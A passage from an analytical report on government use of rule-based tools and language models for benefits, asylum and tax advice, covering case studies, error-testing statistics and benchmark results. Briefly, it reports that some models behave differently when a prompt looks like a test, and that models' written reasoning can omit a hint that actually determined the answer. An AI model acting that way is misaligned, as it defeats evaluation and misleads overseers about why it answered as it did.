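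Open Rights Group concludes that the tool has done worse since the rollout than in the pilot. It may have, but the tests differ. In the pilot, a summary could fail for missing information. In 2026, reviewers consider whether a summary left out the most important facts when they score its relevance, but a summary cannot fail for a low relevance score. The later test is therefore more lenient on omissions, which makes the higher failure rate more worrying. But reviewers can now fail an accurate summary for not being useful, which was not a stated ground for failure in the pilot.

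The campaigners also calculate that specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries, assuming about 70,000 cases in four months. The ministry has not published the true number, but 70,000 is probably too high, because the whole queue of undecided claims had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. Even if the tool produced only a tenth as many summaries, specialists checked about 3 per cent of them.

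The change in procedure since the pilot matters more than the exact failure rate. In the pilot, specialists removed the bad summaries before officers could rely on them, so the comparison of decisions did not measure what officers do with a bad summary. Officers now receive whatever the tool writes, and they reported only seven problems to the inbox in four months. The ministry's routine quality reviews check whether an officer considered all the documents, but not whether the summary was right.

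The search tool now gets less scrutiny than the summaries. In April 2026 Norris said experts were still testing it, and in August Anna Turley, the next minister, confirmed that testing had stopped. According to another ministerial answer, Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the ministry logs every question officers type, so it could rerun a random sample and compare the answers with the policy notes.

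There is no sign yet that the saved minutes have led to faster decisions. Open Rights Group found that officers made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims may explain these changes, so they are not evidence that the tools slowed officers down. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes the ministry's promise to publish updated evaluations and reports that the Chief Inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning the next year's inspections.

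### Caddy and its supervisors

Citizens Advice, a British charity that advises the public on matters such as benefits, debt and housing, kept the advance check that the Home Office dropped. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team, developed the charity's assistant, Caddy, with local offices around Stockport and Oldham. The charity's advisers do not decide claims, but UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports plans to try the tool in several government departments.

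An adviser with a client types a question into the office's usual chat software. Caddy searches GOV.UK, the government's public website, and AdviserNet, the charity's own guidance, and drafts an answer, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025). The draft includes links to its sources. According to Stanford Law School, a supervisor reviews, edits and approves the draft before the adviser sees it. The developers' guide, *Introducing Caddy*, limits the tool to teams with experienced staff who can verify its answers.

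Andreas Varotsis, i.AI's head of AI capability, said that in early trials 80 per cent of Caddy's answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. The figure comes from the team that built the tool, and it measures supervisors' approval, not correctness. If a busy supervisor approves a wrong answer, the figure rises. To find the error rate, someone other than the supervisor would need to check a sample of approved answers against the law, and ideally follow some clients to see whether the advice proved sound.

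Some of the 20 per cent of drafts that needed changes may only have needed clearer wording, but others would presumably have misled an adviser who saw them unchecked. The safeguard therefore depends on supervisors reading every draft closely, including the four in five that need no change. Caddy saves the office work only if checking a draft is quicker than answering the adviser's question directly.

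An edit also corrects only one answer. If the mistake comes from an AdviserNet page, the next adviser who types the same question may get the same mistake, unless the supervisor also tells whoever maintains the page. If it comes from GOV.UK, Citizens Advice has to persuade a government department to correct the page.

### The Nava chatbot in Los Angeles

The chatbot behind the Los Angeles experiment was also tested in real offices. Nava, an American company that builds software for public programmes, made it for caseworkers who help people apply for benefits. When a caseworker asks about a programme's rules, the chatbot retrieves passages from sources Nava has chosen and answers in plain language, with links to them. Nava designed it to reply that it does not know when those sources do not cover the question. No supervisor sees the answer first, so the caseworker has to decide whether to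 follow the links before advising the client.

*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers from six organisations. The evaluators compared caseworkers with and without the chatbot, but did not assign them at random. Two of the six evaluators worked for Nava and four for universities.

About 65 per cent of the caseworkers who had the chatbot used it. They typed an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. When asked how likely they were to recommend the chatbot, 40 per cent of caseworkers were enthusiastic and about 29 per cent were unenthusiastic, giving a net score of only 11. The evaluators could not establish whether the chatbot made the work easier to learn or less stressful, because the sample was small and too few people answered the final survey.

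The report's main finding, that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40 per cent, comes from the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, not from the offices. The 40 per cent must be a relative gain, from the 49 per cent of questions that caseworkers got right without help to about 69 per cent, which leaves nearly a third of the answers wrong. The questions were deliberately difficult, so accuracy on everyday questions could be much higher. Nobody measured whether the clients of the 61 caseworkers received correct advice or the benefits they were due.

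Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons for the modest use. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that the tool existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, or preferred official websites. Some feared passing on outdated rules and wanted every answer to show when it was last updated. This request is sensible because a link shows where a rule came from but not whether it is still in force. A date would help only if it recorded when somebody last compared the source with the law, rather than when the software last copied the page.

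Nava has since moved on to a tool that fills in application forms. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) reports that about a dozen staff of a Riverside County agency were trying it in March 2026. A false entry on a form could do more lasting harm than a wrong answer in a chat, because it goes to the official who decides the claim, who may never learn that software supplied it. A dozen users are probably too few to show how often the tool makes serious mistakes, though they can show whether it is workable.

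### A control group in Colorado

Colorado's labour department allowed the strictest test, a randomised trial that did not use live claims. Adjudicators rated the question-drafting system highly but did no better with it than without it.

Magesh and colleagues compared questions about past claims written by the model alone, by adjudicators working with it, and by adjudicators working unaided. The department's quality staff scored the questions, and the researchers recorded the time taken. Claimants' records could not leave the state's secure computers, so the researchers used models they could download and run there, and trained them further on the department's past claims. More capable commercial models might have helped the adjudicators more.

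This system had learned from old cases what to ask, so it had no library of guidance that somebody could correct. If adjudicators had habitually overlooked a line of questioning, the model could omit it too. An adjudicator could still add a question to the draft, but to change what the model tended to suggest, the department would have to alter the model's instructions or retrain it.

Even this trial could not show whether better questions would have led to more correct decisions, because the claims were already closed and no worker or employer could answer the new questions. Federal and state teams already audit a random selection of unemployment decisions every quarter for correct application of the law and adequate reasons. If Colorado gave the system to a randomly chosen half of its adjudicators, researchers could use those audits to compare the two groups' decisions, provided the auditors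 did not know which adjudicators had used it.

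## Advice to the public: tax questionnaires and chatbots

Tax agencies and cities now offer both rule-based questionnaires and language model chatbots to explain to people how the law applies to them. An official who doubts a program's advice can ask a colleague or look up the guidance, but a taxpayer or shop owner using a government website may have nobody to ask, and may be there because an adviser costs too much.

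### A questionnaire without the exceptions

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has a rule-based tool called the Interactive Tax Assistant. A user picks a topic, such as whether they can deduct a medical expense, and answers a series of questions, each depending on the earlier answers. The tool then displays a conclusion. According to a book review on the law blog Notice & Comment, federal agencies have so far made only limited use of AI in such guidance tools.

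*Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) reports on a study of such tools across the federal government from 2019 through 2023. In *Simplexity*, another chapter of the same book, the two law professors define the term as a clear and simple explanation of the law that does not mention or reduce its complexity. Agencies have a good reason to write this way, since most people would not understand an exact statement of the tax code.

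A questionnaire gives designers another reason to leave out exceptions, because each one needs at least one more question. If a deduction has six rare exceptions, an exact questionnaire must ask everyone questions that matter to hardly anyone, and some people will give up. Leaving out the exceptions gives most users a correct answer sooner but gives the rest a wrong one. The Australian veterans' system kept its long chains of conditions, but trained officers worked through them.

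Blank and Osofsky (2023) distinguish the Assistant's answers that are consistent with tax law from those that simplify it in the taxpayer's favour. A favourable simplification can still do harm, because someone who relies on it to claim a deduction may have to repay the money. A simplification that goes against the taxpayer is harder to discover, because people who are wrongly told that they cannot deduct an expense don't claim it, so no dispute brings the mistake to the agency's attention.

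For years, a printed IRS guide, Publication 590, gave a simple answer that departed from the law. Once a year, Americans can take money out of an individual retirement account without paying tax on it if they put it back, or into another such account, within 60 days. The guide gave the limit as one per account, so a person with two accounts could do it twice. In *Bobrow v. Commissioner* (2014), the US Tax Court held that the limit covered all of a person's accounts together. Anyone who had followed the guide could have owed tax on the second withdrawal. The IRS corrected the guide and applied the court's reading to other taxpayers only from 2015.

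A mistake like this can also end up in a questionnaire. The tax law blog Procedurally Taxing notes that the IRS relies on its publications when it designs automated guidance. Staff review changes to the publications extensively, but they had left the retirement account rule in place. Courts can rarely correct such errors because most guidance is not open to judicial review.

### An employment test that can end without a result

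HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, introduced its Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST) tool in 2017. According to HMRC's *Check employment status for tax (CEST)*, the tool gives the authority's view of whether a worker is employed or self-employed for tax purposes, which determines who has to work out and pay the tax.

HMRC's *ESM11000*, the contents page of its manual for the tool, lists the topics of the questions. They include whether the worker holds an office, such as a directorship, and whether they must do the work personally or could send a substitute. Other questions cover how far the hirer controls what the worker does and how, when and where they do it, and what financial risk the worker takes.

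Suppose a web designer works at a client's office during hours the client sets, but buys her own equipment and could send a replacement if the client approved. Some of these facts suggest employment and others self-employment. A court would weigh them together. CEST applies fixed rules to the user's answers and displays "unable to determine" when those rules do not settle the matter.

HMRC's Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST) tool often fails to give a determination. In November 2019 HMRC released an enhanced version, developed with more than 300 outside organisations and individuals, which it hoped would make the questions clearer and reduce user error, according to its *Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST) usage data*. Over the next twelve months, 188,719 of 975,416 uses, or 19 per cent, ended without a determination. *What if HMRC's CEST tool is unable to make an IR35 determination?*,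 a page by CoComply, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, gives freedom-of-information figures for 2023–24: 64 per cent self-employed, 17 per cent employed and 19 per cent undetermined. These percentages count uses rather than people, and one hirer may run the same contract several times with slightly different answers, so the share of users who never got a result could be lower.

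Critics have also complained since the early days that CEST leaves out mutuality of obligation, a legal requirement for an employment contract. It roughly means that the hirer must pay and the worker must do the work. Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, reported that the questions behind CEST's decisions did not consider this. HMRC replied in December 2017 that the tool was for people with an existing or future contract, and that no contract could exist without mutuality. HMRC still takes this position in *ESM11036*, which explains that CEST covers the point by asking whether a contract is or will be in place, and cites a 2024 court decision about football referees on what makes a contract.

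HMRC's reply is reasonable for a single job with agreed pay, but it leaves the user to answer a legal question. A freelancer who has worked for the same client on and off for years, with neither side promising anything further, may not know whether she has one continuing contract or a series of short ones. If she clicks "yes", the tool treats her answer as fact. The British nationality program did the same when its user confirmed that William had the right of abode.

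CoComply considers CEST's share of self-employed results suspiciously high and blames the tool's assumption that mutual obligations exist. But that assumption should, if anything, produce too many "employed" results, because the absence of mutual obligations can only rule employment out. The high share must have some other cause, perhaps that hirers use CEST mostly for contracts they have already written as self-employment.

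### Charlie and the people on the telephone

The Canada Revenue Agency launched a chatbot called Charlie in early 2020, at first to explain pandemic benefits. By March 2024 Charlie had answered more than 12.5 million questions, according to the agency's *Thematic Briefings*. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada asked Charlie six questions, two each on individual tax, benefits and business tax. Charlie answered two correctly, while other AI tools publicly available online answered five.

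A Canadian Press story, CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), describes Charlie as a rule-based chatbot that took its answers from scripts staff had written in advance, so its failure was not that of a language model. The agency also had a language model chatbot at the time. It had launched a trial version in March 2025, and the Union of Taxation Employees' *Minutes of the Technological Change Sub-Committee Meeting* (2025) record the plan to run it alongside the existing chatbot. The auditors reported no result for the trial version. The public tools that did better were presumably language models, so if anything the test favours the newer technology, but six questions are too few to be confident of that.

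In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, Auditor General Karen Hogan explained Charlie's score. She said Charlie struggled with business questions because the agency had loaded it only with general information about personal income tax. According to the agency's own briefing, Charlie also covered certain benefits. Perhaps Charlie answered the two personal tax questions correctly and failed the other four, but the auditors did not publish the results by subject. They also did not report whether Charlie's failed answers were false or were scripted replies that missed the point.

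The auditors called the agency's staff 167 times between February and May 2025 with general questions of the same kind. They also listened to a sample of recorded calls from real taxpayers. The table shows the share of the staff's answers that were accurate.

| General questions | Individual tax | Benefits | Business tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' test calls | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Recorded calls from the public | 50% | 89% | 80% |

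With the three subjects weighted equally, as in Charlie's test, staff answered about 42 per cent of the auditors' questions correctly. Charlie answered 33 per cent correctly, so it was not clearly worse than a telephone call, for which people waited an average of 31 minutes. Staff did much better on the recorded calls, which suggests that the auditors' questions were harder than those people usually ask.

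The 17 per cent figure comes from a small sample. The Canada Revenue Agency first told a parliamentary committee that it was based on all 167 calls, but the agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) later explained that only 50 of them concerned individual tax. The true rate for such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

### New York's chatbot and the new Canadian one

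New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop" for business owners. In March 2024 reporters from The Markup, a technology news outlet, found that it was telling businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), it failed to give the correct minimum wage and told users that a business could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. A café owner who followed that answer would have broken the law with no sign that anything was wrong.

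Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), but kept the chatbot online and argued that it needed real use to improve. The city corrected some answers. It also added a warning that users should "not use its responses as legal or professional advice", as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported. Business owners were thus told not to rely on the chatbot for finding out the rules, which was its purpose. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut the chatbot down.

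The Markup's reporters chose questions that might expose mistakes, so their findings show how serious the errors could be but not how common they were. The chatbot also dates from 2023, and a newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

Canada has since moved its tax chatbot to a language model. In November 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency expanded the new version to draw on more than 18,000 of its web pages, up from 6,000, according to the agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025) reports that the new version scored about 90 per cent in tests before release, though nobody had confirmed that rate in ordinary use. If it receives as many questions as Charlie did, roughly three million a year, a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 300,000 wrong answers a year.

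The new chatbot also does a different job from CEST, which collects the facts of a case and applies its rules to them. The Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* states that the chatbot answers only general questions and that users should not type in personal or financial details. The chatbot can explain a rule, but the user has to work out whether it fits their case. Even an accurate answer can therefore lead to a wrong tax return if the user doesn't realise that an exception applies to them.

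The IRS also has chatbots, separate from the Interactive Tax Assistant, but it can't tell how well they work. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found the agency's performance data unreliable. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) warns that people may file incorrect returns because of what a chatbot told them.

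### Who pays for a wrong answer

HMRC offers users the most protection. It promises to stand by a CEST result as long as the information the user gave remains accurate and fits HMRC's guidance. HMRC should therefore bear the loss if it has coded a rule wrongly, but the user bears it if they misread a question. Misreading is a real risk with questions about substitutes and control. *Are you completing the CEST tool correctly?*, from LITRG, a British group that campaigns on tax for people on low incomes, warns that answers which don't reflect day-to-day working arrangements can make the result unreliable. The promise also doesn't help users who got "unable to determine", since there is no result for HMRC to stand by.

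The IRS makes no such promise for its questionnaire. It states in a disclaimer that the answers are not written advice under section 6404(f) of the tax code, which cancels penalties when the agency's own written advice caused the mistake. A person who follows a wrong answer still owes the correct tax and cannot use that section to avoid a penalty. *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2021) connects this kind of guidance with a two-tiered legal system. People who can't pay an adviser will depend on the free explanation and miss the exceptions an adviser would tell them about.

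New York's warning left the risk with the business owner. Canada's terms are even more blunt, telling people to use the chatbot's information "at your own risk".

Canadian law treats wrong advice from the agency's staff in much the same way. In *Why taxpayers cannot rely on advice from the CRA*, the tax lawyer David Rotfleisch describes the case of an incorporated truck driver who acted on information from the agency and then received a higher tax bill. The Tax Court dismissed the appeal because it has to apply the law, whatever an official said. The agency can waive penalties and interest that result from its own errors, but not the tax itself, according to Mondaq's *Taxpayer reassessed for acting on information given to him by the CRA*. For other losses, it refers people to its complaints process under the Taxpayer Bill of Rights, which judges have found to have no legal force, the Western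 Standard reports.

There is a case for making people pay the tax anyway, since they owed it all along and an official's mistake should not let one person pay less than a neighbour in the same position. But that argument does not cover their other losses. They may have set their prices or taken a job because of the advice, and someone who was wrongly told that they did not qualify for a benefit may have gone without it for years.

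People also have to show what the agency told them. CEST users can keep a copy of their answers and the result. Chatbot users need to save the conversation, because the Canadian agency does not keep a chat history for them and asking again may produce a different answer. The Auditor General found that when the agency's reviewers noticed that staff had given a telephone caller wrong information, nobody gave the caller the correct information.

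HMRC can make its promise partly because CEST has a limited set of questions and outcomes, which staff can check before anyone uses it. No agency can check every answer a language model might write, so such a promise is riskier for a chatbot. But that doesn't explain why the IRS makes no such promise about a questionnaire whose answers it also fixed in advance.

### Whether the user can tell

"Unable to determine" is the only one of these failures that users are sure to notice. It frustrates the people with the most difficult cases, who may have to pay for advice, but they know they need it. In the Interactive Tax Assistant, somebody whose exception the designer left out sees the same definite conclusion as everyone else. They could discover the problem only by reading the law or a fuller guide, which the tool was supposed to save them from doing.

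A language model's wrong answer is even harder to recognise, because it responds to the person's own words and may include plausible reasons. New York's warning did little to help, since it applied equally to right and wrong answers. A café owner who took it seriously would have had to check every answer, and one who had already received several good answers would probably have stopped checking.

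Designers can make a chatbot decline some questions, as Nava did with its tool for caseworkers in Los Angeles. But CEST declines according to fixed rules that HMRC can test, whereas a language model can fail to detect that its sources don't cover a question, just as it can give a wrong answer. Charlie shows that a scripted chatbot also needs a reliable way to detect questions outside its material. A business owner could not see from the chat window that the agency had loaded mainly personal tax information.

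## Finding errors and explaining advice: rulebases and language models compared

People who get a wrong answer from a tax questionnaire or chatbot often cannot tell that it is wrong, so the agency has to find the errors itself. How it should search for them depends on how the program goes wrong. A rulebase with a wrong rule repeats the mistake in every case the rule applies to. A language model also makes some mistakes every time, but it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, or right in one wording and wrong in another.

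### One wrong rule

An experiment with American tax forms shows how much damage a single rule can do. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn the forms and their official instructions into programs, with a small function for each line. Each finished program is a rulebase and runs without a language model.

The researchers tested each program on tax returns with known correct results, which accountants had prepared. For the 2024 tax year, one program written by GPT-5.5 got 91 per cent of the lines right but only 18 of the 51 returns. The main cause was an error in the function that calculates line 35a, the refund, which made every return that ended in a refund wrong.

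Checking a single return with a refund is enough to reveal a fault like this, and correcting one function fixes all later returns. The agency can also list the people affected, since they are the taxpayers whose records show a refund. Colorado would have had more trouble making such a list, because workarounds had left false information in its records.

Choosing the right tests is the difficult part. Han and colleagues counted how many branches their tests reached, meaning the alternative paths a program takes depending on whether a condition holds. With at most two returns per form, the tests ran about 95 per cent of the lines but only 44 per cent of the branches. The full set of 51 returns ran 73 per cent of the branches. All 51 could have come out right even if a mistake in an untested branch affected every taxpayer with some unusual circumstance. Citron's proposal to run test cases with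 known answers therefore works only as well as the cases chosen, and somebody who knows the law has to think of unusual ones, such as the cancer patient with savings.

### Errors that vary

Suppose a language model gets a certain benefits question wrong 2 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that all *n* trials come out right is 0.98 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5 per cent when *n* is 149. An agency therefore needs 149 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is three divided by the error rate, so finding an error that occurs once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 trials.

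The same arithmetic applies to a sample of finished decisions. Groothuis found no errors of content in 200 Dutch housing benefit decisions. If 1.5 per cent of all the decisions had been wrong, a random sample of 200 would have contained no errors only about 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is therefore 1.5 per cent, or about 15,000 of the year's 1,031,000 decisions. The result is consistent with no errors at all, but also with several thousand. This holds for any random sample of decisions, whether a rulebase, a language model or a person made them.

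If a chatbot's errors are independent from one run to the next, an agency can find most of the people it misled by running their questions again. Suppose 10,000 claimants each ask a yes-or-no question, and about 200 get a wrong answer. A second run also produces about 200 wrong answers, nearly all of them for different people. The two runs disagree in about 392 cases, which include about 196 of the 200 people misled by the first run. Staff can then check 392 answers against the law instead of 10,000. To do this, the agency must have saved the original questions and answers.

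Repetition can also prevent such errors. If the software runs each question three times and gives the majority answer, an error rate of 2 per cent falls to about 0.12 per cent, provided the errors are independent. Neither method helps with an error that the model makes every time.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 hard questions from real court cases to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, using the setting that makes output least random. Given exactly the same question, a model sometimes picked one party as the winner and sometimes the other. Those models are now old, but answers still vary. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice. Its two lists scored 78 per cent for agreement, where 100 is a complete match, while two human experts scored 88 per cent. For the citations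 attached to the issues, agreement was 73 per cent for the model and 97 per cent for the experts. A list of issues leaves more room for harmless variation than a yes or no answer, so these scores are not error rates.

A language model's answer can depend on how a question is worded, even when the random element is switched off. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded general knowledge and mathematics questions without changing their meaning. Average accuracy usually moved by five percentage points or less, but for some models up to 23 per cent of questions changed between right and wrong, with gains on some questions offsetting losses on others. The models tested, including GPT-4.1, were old, and the questions were not about law. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, found a similar effect in law, though with small models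 and few cases. When they reworded a question about whether a state had violated human rights, five models changed their verdicts in 14 to 23 per cent of cases.

An agency that tests each question in only one wording may estimate its chatbot's average accuracy well but still not know which questions the chatbot answers reliably. Two officers with identical cases may also get different advice because they phrase the question differently. Governments bought rulebases partly to prevent such inconsistency.

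### Errors that a model repeats

Language models can also fail as consistently as a wrong rule. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied rules with an exception to an exception. For example, a claimant must repay an overpayment unless the office caused it, but must repay it anyway if she knew about the mistake. They used two British immigration requirements and two invented sets of rules, one for certifying spacecraft crew and missions.

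In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft scenarios right. The researchers then ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong. The 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a right answer is about 4 per cent if the seven scenarios are pooled, but about 26 per cent for any one scenario, which had only ten reruns. Even so, the majority answer from repeated runs would almost certainly still have been wrong.

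In that first test, all of the model's errors were rejections of people who qualified. Simpson and colleagues tried to correct this by telling the model to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly accepted 20 applicants, and its accuracy dropped from 90 to 65 per cent. Correcting one function in a rulebase can also cause new errors, as the Australian compliance framework showed, but the programmer can at least see which other rules use that function.

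The three work for Aethis, a company with a competing rule engine, and they designed the scenarios to expose this weakness. Their later results also weaken the case against language models. By April most of the failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. The improvement in accuracy is welcome, but it also shows that an agency's test results may become outdated without any announcement. Some models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so good results in testing may not carry over to real claims.

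### Errors that cluster in one group

An average error rate of 2 per cent can mean that every claimant runs a small risk, or that the model gets 40 per cent of answers wrong for a group that makes up 5 per cent of claimants, such as recent immigrants, and none wrong for anybody else. A random sample of 149 claims has the same 95 per cent chance of containing an error either way. But in the second case it would include only about seven claims from the affected group and perhaps three errors, too few to establish a pattern. If the agency instead checked ten claims from that group, it would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and would know which group to investigate further.

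The difference between random samples and chosen test cases is greater with a rulebase. Suppose a housing benefit rule is wrong for every widowed tenant who has a lodger, and one applicant in 500 is in that position. About 2,060 of the 1,031,000 Dutch decisions would be wrong, yet a random sample of 200 would include no such tenant 67 per cent of the time. One test case chosen to cover these tenants would reveal the fault. An agency needs both methods because random samples can catch errors nobody thought of, and chosen cases can reach groups that random samples miss.

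There is still little evidence on which groups a language model fails. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) reports average scores on American food stamp questions ranging from 86 per cent on certification periods to 41 per cent on denials, but those topics had only two and three questions respectively. Among topics with at least 20 questions, scores lie between 55 and 60 per cent, which suggests that errors cluster much less by topic. The experts who worked on the test thought that models struggled with recent changes to immigrants' eligibility. This is plausible, but only six questions covered citizenship and immigration status.

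The way people write can also suggest which groups they belong to. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) describes a test of whether this affects models' answers about government benefits. The test used 100 questions and two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and compared how often the models called people eligible when the language of the question suggested a different age, ethnicity or other characteristic. An agency could run this comparison on its own chatbot. A rulebase that receives only facts entered in fixed fields cannot react to a claimant's dialect, although its rules may still treat some groups unlawfully.

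### How accurate models now are

Language models' scores on tax returns have risen quickly. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) reported in July that the best model correctly completed less than a third of a set of fairly simple federal returns. Han and colleagues tested newer models on the same project's returns for the 2025 tax year, comparing models that worked out the returns directly with models that wrote a program to do it. The table gives the share of returns with no mistake on any line.

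| Model | Works out the return | Works it out with web search | Writes a program | Writes and debugs a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not reported | 62.5% | 95% |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the standard is strict. Working directly, GPT-6 got 83 per cent of individual lines right, but a return with one wrong line counts as wrong. It did far better when it wrote rules for a computer to apply. To debug a program, a model ran it on sample returns with known answers and corrected it wherever the results differed. The researchers also tried their own line-by-line method of repair, which did as well as ordinary debugging with GPT-6 but worse with the other three models.

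The models and the programs in this comparison may not have been tested on exactly the same returns, because the percentages in the first two columns fit about 50 returns and those in the last two fit 40. The returns were not a random sample of what taxpayers file, and even if they had been, a perfect score on 40 would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 7 per cent. Tax forms are also easier to code than most law, because the tax agency has already broken the statute into numbered steps.

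Benefits questions are harder for models to answer well. By October 2026 the best score on Vals AI's food stamp test was 77 per cent, from Claude Opus 5. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 71 per cent, so upgrading a model does not guarantee better advice. The test gives credit for separate points in each answer, so a score of 77 per cent does not mean that 23 per cent of the answers would have misled somebody. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) reports a top score of 78 per cent on research questions about corporate tax. Models did best at calculation and worse at working out which rules and rulings applied.

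The food stamp test also shows how much a model's answers depend on the facts it has. In the June 2026 analysis, models averaged 28 per cent when they had to answer without asking questions or searching the web. Allowing only web search raised the average to 33 per cent, while allowing only follow-up questions to the user raised it to 53 per cent. Expert systems always had the advantage of asking the user questions, which a chatbot loses if it answers the first message immediately.

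One of the best results comes from *Silicon Formalism*, in which Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an invented dispute about a car accident that 61 American federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. The question was which state's law applied, which determined whether the injured woman's damages were capped. The judges followed the law, as the experiment defined it, 52 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs.

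GPT-5's two hundred runs without an error support a much narrower conclusion than the Dutch housing result, because they were 25 repeats of eight versions of one dispute. They show that the model handled this dispute reliably, but are little evidence of how it would handle the next one. In half of the runs, the law was a flexible standard, which pointed to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 always chose the state where both people lived. Posner and Saran were not certain that the standard required this, and some judges may have been using the freedom it gave them. An agency should not take perfect uniformity as proof of accuracy where the law gives an official discretion.

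Legally irrelevant facts can also sway some models. *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier study by the same two researchers, used a war crimes appeal and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Half of the newer models that could take in the whole case file responded to this difference. On open-textured terms, *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models gave unstable answers about what ordinary words in a law mean.

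Models may score highly partly because they saw the answers in training. Tax researchers have used the same public set of invented cases since 2020. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, changed the amounts in the cases and in the rules, then recalculated the right answers. They found that memorisation had inflated the models' scores and that performance was unstable after the changes. A system that used a model only to translate each case into formal facts, and a rule engine to apply the law, was less affected. Benefit rates and income limits also change every year, so an agency should test a model on figures the model cannot have seen.

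None of these scores measures how well a model would advise an agency's own officers. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) examined more than 1,300 papers on tests for AI systems and found none that met all its criteria for public-sector use, such as realistic tasks and suitable measures. An agency has to build a test from its own claims, with answers its legal staff have worked out.

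### The trace and the stated reasons

An officer who doubts a rulebase's conclusion can check the trace, a record of what the program did. If a condition in it is wrong, correcting that condition changes the result. However, the trace does not show whether the rules comply with the law. A trace of Robodebt's averaging would have shown every step, but not that the method was unlawful.

A language model gives reasons in a more readable form than a rulebase does, often with links to the law. An officer can check whether the cited passage exists, is described accurately and applies to the claimant. If so, the officer can adopt the reasoning and defend it, even though those reasons may not have produced the model's answer.

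Researchers have tested this by adding a misleading hint to a question. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the model changes its answer to match the hint, but its written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. An officer might unintentionally supply such a hint by typing "I think this man is not eligible, but please check". If the model then agrees, it may cite the income rules even though the officer's remark determined its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that plausible legal reasoning can similarly hide a bias learned in training.

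Sadhu and colleagues tested whether models apply the provisions they cite. They asked models whether a confidentiality agreement contained a certain obligation, then asked the same about a different obligation. For 12 of the 30 agreements, the correct answers to the two questions differed, so a model that applied the relevant obligation had to change its answer. Six models did so in only 50 to 67 per cent of these cases, and got at least one of the two answers wrong in the rest. Yet across all the researchers' tests, models named the correct legal authority in 67 to 100 per cent of their answers. Naming the right provision was therefore poor evidence that a model had applied it.

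These were small models that anyone can download, and the samples were tiny, so the rates may not hold for the strongest commercial models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which a model's written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. On that evidence, the steps of a long benefit calculation deserve more trust than a short justification for a yes-or-no answer.

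The difference matters most when an agency tries to repair a fault. A rulebase's trace leads the programmer to the faulty rule, but a language model's stated reasons may lead staff to rewrite guidance that had nothing to do with the error. A more dependable method is to change the facts and see whether the answer changes. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) proposes testing legal models with some changes that should alter the outcome and others that should not. For a benefit sanction, an agency could add that the claimant's child was in hospital, which should matter, and separately change only the claimant's name, which should not. The results would show which of these facts influenced the advice, even if the model's explanation did not.

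### What a language model can do that a rulebase cannot

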